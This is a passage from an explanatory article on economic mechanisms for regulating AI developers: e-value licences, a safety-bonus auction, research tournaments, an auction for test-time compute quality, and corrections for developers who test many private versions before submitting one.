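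This problem is less serious when the regulator can ask many questions. It could calculate one e-value from the law answers and another from the medicine answers, and base the licence on the smaller one. The smaller e-value averages at most 1 for version A, because its medicine e-value does, and for version B, because its law e-value does. A product that scores 75% in both subjects would eventually produce strong evidence in each. A regulator with enough data can therefore enforce this checklist quite well, although products that only just meet it would need very long tests.

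In one of three experiments, the researchers simulated a provider that blended three forbidden patterns of results. A regulator that tested only against each pattern separately gave the provider a profitable licence, while one that also tested against blends did not.

Another experiment used pictures of birds in which most waterbirds appear against water, so a model can score well by using the background. The entry fee was 15 and the maximum licence 250. The licence for a model trained to avoid this shortcut rose to the maximum, while an ordinary model never recovered its fee. The difference came mainly from hard pictures, such as waterbirds on land. But the researchers had defined the forbidden behaviour using the ordinary model, so the experiment doesn't show that a regulator could catch a shortcut it hadn't seen before.

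The last experiment simulated a limit on the gap between two groups' approval rates. The licence used the difference between individual decisions, which can differ by chance even when the groups' rates are equal. This overstates the gap, so the rule kept out unfair providers but also discouraged some just within the limit.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues assume that one provider's outcome doesn't depend on what other providers do. This assumption fits a regulator that can approve any number of products, but not a ranking or a contract that only one developer can win.

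### Rewarding the safer of two developers

A regulator can use competition to encourage developers to do more than the minimum. Under an ordinary safety threshold, a developer has no reason to spend more than it takes to pass. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose adding a bonus, such as a tax credit or a faster review:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety.
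2. Each developer decides how much to spend on safety and submits its model.
3. The regulator rejects every model below the minimum and pairs the others at random.
4. Both developers in a pair may release their models, but only the one with the safer model gets the bonus.

This is an all-pay auction, because developers can't recover what they spent on safety if they lose. If meeting the minimum costs *p* and a developer values the bonus at *v*, its spending in equilibrium is

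$$b = p + vF(v) - \int_0^v F(z)\,dz$$

where *F*(*v*) is the share of participating developers that value the bonus at less than *v*. Suppose the minimum costs $10 million and developers' values for the bonus are spread evenly between $0 and $4 million. A developer that values the bonus at $2 million spends $10.5 million, and one that values it at $4 million spends $12 million. Spending more would raise their chances of winning by too little to justify the cost.

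In simulations with 100,000 developers, the auction raised participation by up to 15% and average spending by up to 20%, compared with a threshold alone. The gains were largest when the minimum was neither very cheap nor very expensive to meet. But the auction also gives developers a reward that the threshold does not, so some of the gain may come from the reward instead of the competition. The comparison also leaves out the reward's cost to the regulator. The simulated developers follow the calculated strategy, so the results don't show how real companies would respond.

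### Prizes for the best attempt

The auction assumes that a given amount of spending always produces the same level of safety. Research is less predictable, and a developer may build several versions before one turns out well. In 1995 the economist Curtis Taylor analysed research tournaments, in which firms pay for repeated attempts in private and each submits its best result. A sponsor then awards a prize to the best submission.

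Here the sponsor wants firms to make private attempts, so it has no reason to discourage them. But Taylor found that the sponsor does better by limiting how many firms can enter, because each firm puts in less effort when it has more rivals.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the prize is $1 million, each attempt costs $10,000, and every attempt is equally likely to be the best. Each developer decides in advance how many attempts to make.

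| | Two developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per developer | 25 | 9 |
| Total attempts | 50 | 90 |
| Expected profit per developer | $250,000 | $10,000 |

Ten developers make more attempts in total than two, but each can expect only $10,000 after paying for its own attempts. If each first had to spend $100,000 building a base model, all ten would lose money, whereas if only two entered, both would still profit. Limiting entry can therefore make a larger initial investment worthwhile, and it avoids having ten developers pay for similar groundwork. But it may exclude the developer that would have had the best idea.

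### Paying for quality instead of computation

Some providers can change a model's performance after training by letting it do more computation for each answer. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that providers may use too much of it, because customers usually pay for the computation. In the paper's example, each provider charges 25% more than its costs, and a customer values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02.

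| Provider and setting | Accuracy | Cost | Price | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 |
| North, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 |
| South, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 |
| South, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 |

North would win the customer with either setting, so it chooses the high one, which earns it $0.25 instead of $0.06. But the extra 20 points of accuracy are worth only $0.40 to the customer and cost $0.75 to produce.

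The researchers propose an auction in which each provider offers a level of quality and a price. The platform chooses the offer with the greatest value after subtracting the price. The customer then pays the winner an amount that leaves the customer with exactly the value of the runner-up's offer:

$$\text{payment} = \text{winner's quality} - \text{value of the runner-up's offer}$$

The winner's payment doesn't depend on the price it offered, so it can safely offer to work at cost. Its profit is its quality minus its cost, minus the value of the runner-up's offer. It therefore does best by choosing the setting with the largest difference between quality and cost, whatever its rivals do.

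In the example, North offers its low setting at $0.25. South's best offer is its low setting at $0.50, which would leave the customer $0.50 better off. North's accuracy is worth $1.40, so the customer pays North $0.90, keeping the same $0.50 gain, and North earns $0.65. The total benefit rises from $0.80 to $1.15, but North gets all of the increase, and the customer's gain falls from $0.55 to $0.50.

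The auction made customers better off in the researchers' simulations, which used real models' results on mathematics questions but assumed values for accuracy and profit margins. With nine models that don't reason step by step, it raised customers' gain by 29% and lowered providers' profits by 28%. With three reasoning models, it raised customers' gain by 2.8% and tripled providers' profits. Before the auction, the best possible settings would have increased the total benefit by 19% in the first market and 0.6% in the second.

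The auction also discourages duplicate entries. If North entered the same offer twice, its own copy would become the runner-up, and North would be paid only its cost. Like the plan by Cao and colleagues for keeping providers honest, the auction works only if providers don't collude and somebody can measure quality reliably.

### When developers try many versions first

Developers that test many versions in private are a problem for all these schemes. The most important factor is whether a developer can submit a result it has already seen or must submit a version for a new test.

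| Scheme | North may submit its best private result | North must take a new test on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark with a 5% false-pass rate | With 14 failing versions, it has a 51% chance of approval | Each failing version has a 5% chance per paid attempt |
| Licence worth 20 times the fee, with a 5% false-pass rate | With 14 failing versions, the licence is worth 10 times one fee on average | Licences for failing versions are worth no more than the fees on average |
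| Bonus for the safer model | With three equally safe versions against South's one, it wins 75% of the time | Extra versions help only if one really is safer |
| Research tournament | A lucky score can win the prize | Extra attempts help only if they produce a better version |
| Auction for quality | Overstating accuracy by 5 points raises the payment by $0.10 | The platform can base the payment on the quality it measures |

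A new test removes the effect of luck in private trials, as fresh votes do on Arena. If the version does not meet the standard, its average e-value is at most 1, however many other versions North tried first. But the regulator must charge a fee for every official attempt, or North could keep taking new tests until it passed by luck.

If a new test is impractical, the regulator can correct for the number of private tests. The largest of 14 e-values can't exceed their sum, so dividing it by 14 gives a score that again averages at most 1 when all the versions fail. This correction places little burden on a good developer. In the earlier example, a version with a 70% success rate would typically need only about 32 more tasks to make up for it. But the regulator has to know how many versions North tested, and North can understate the number if it ran the tests on its own computers.
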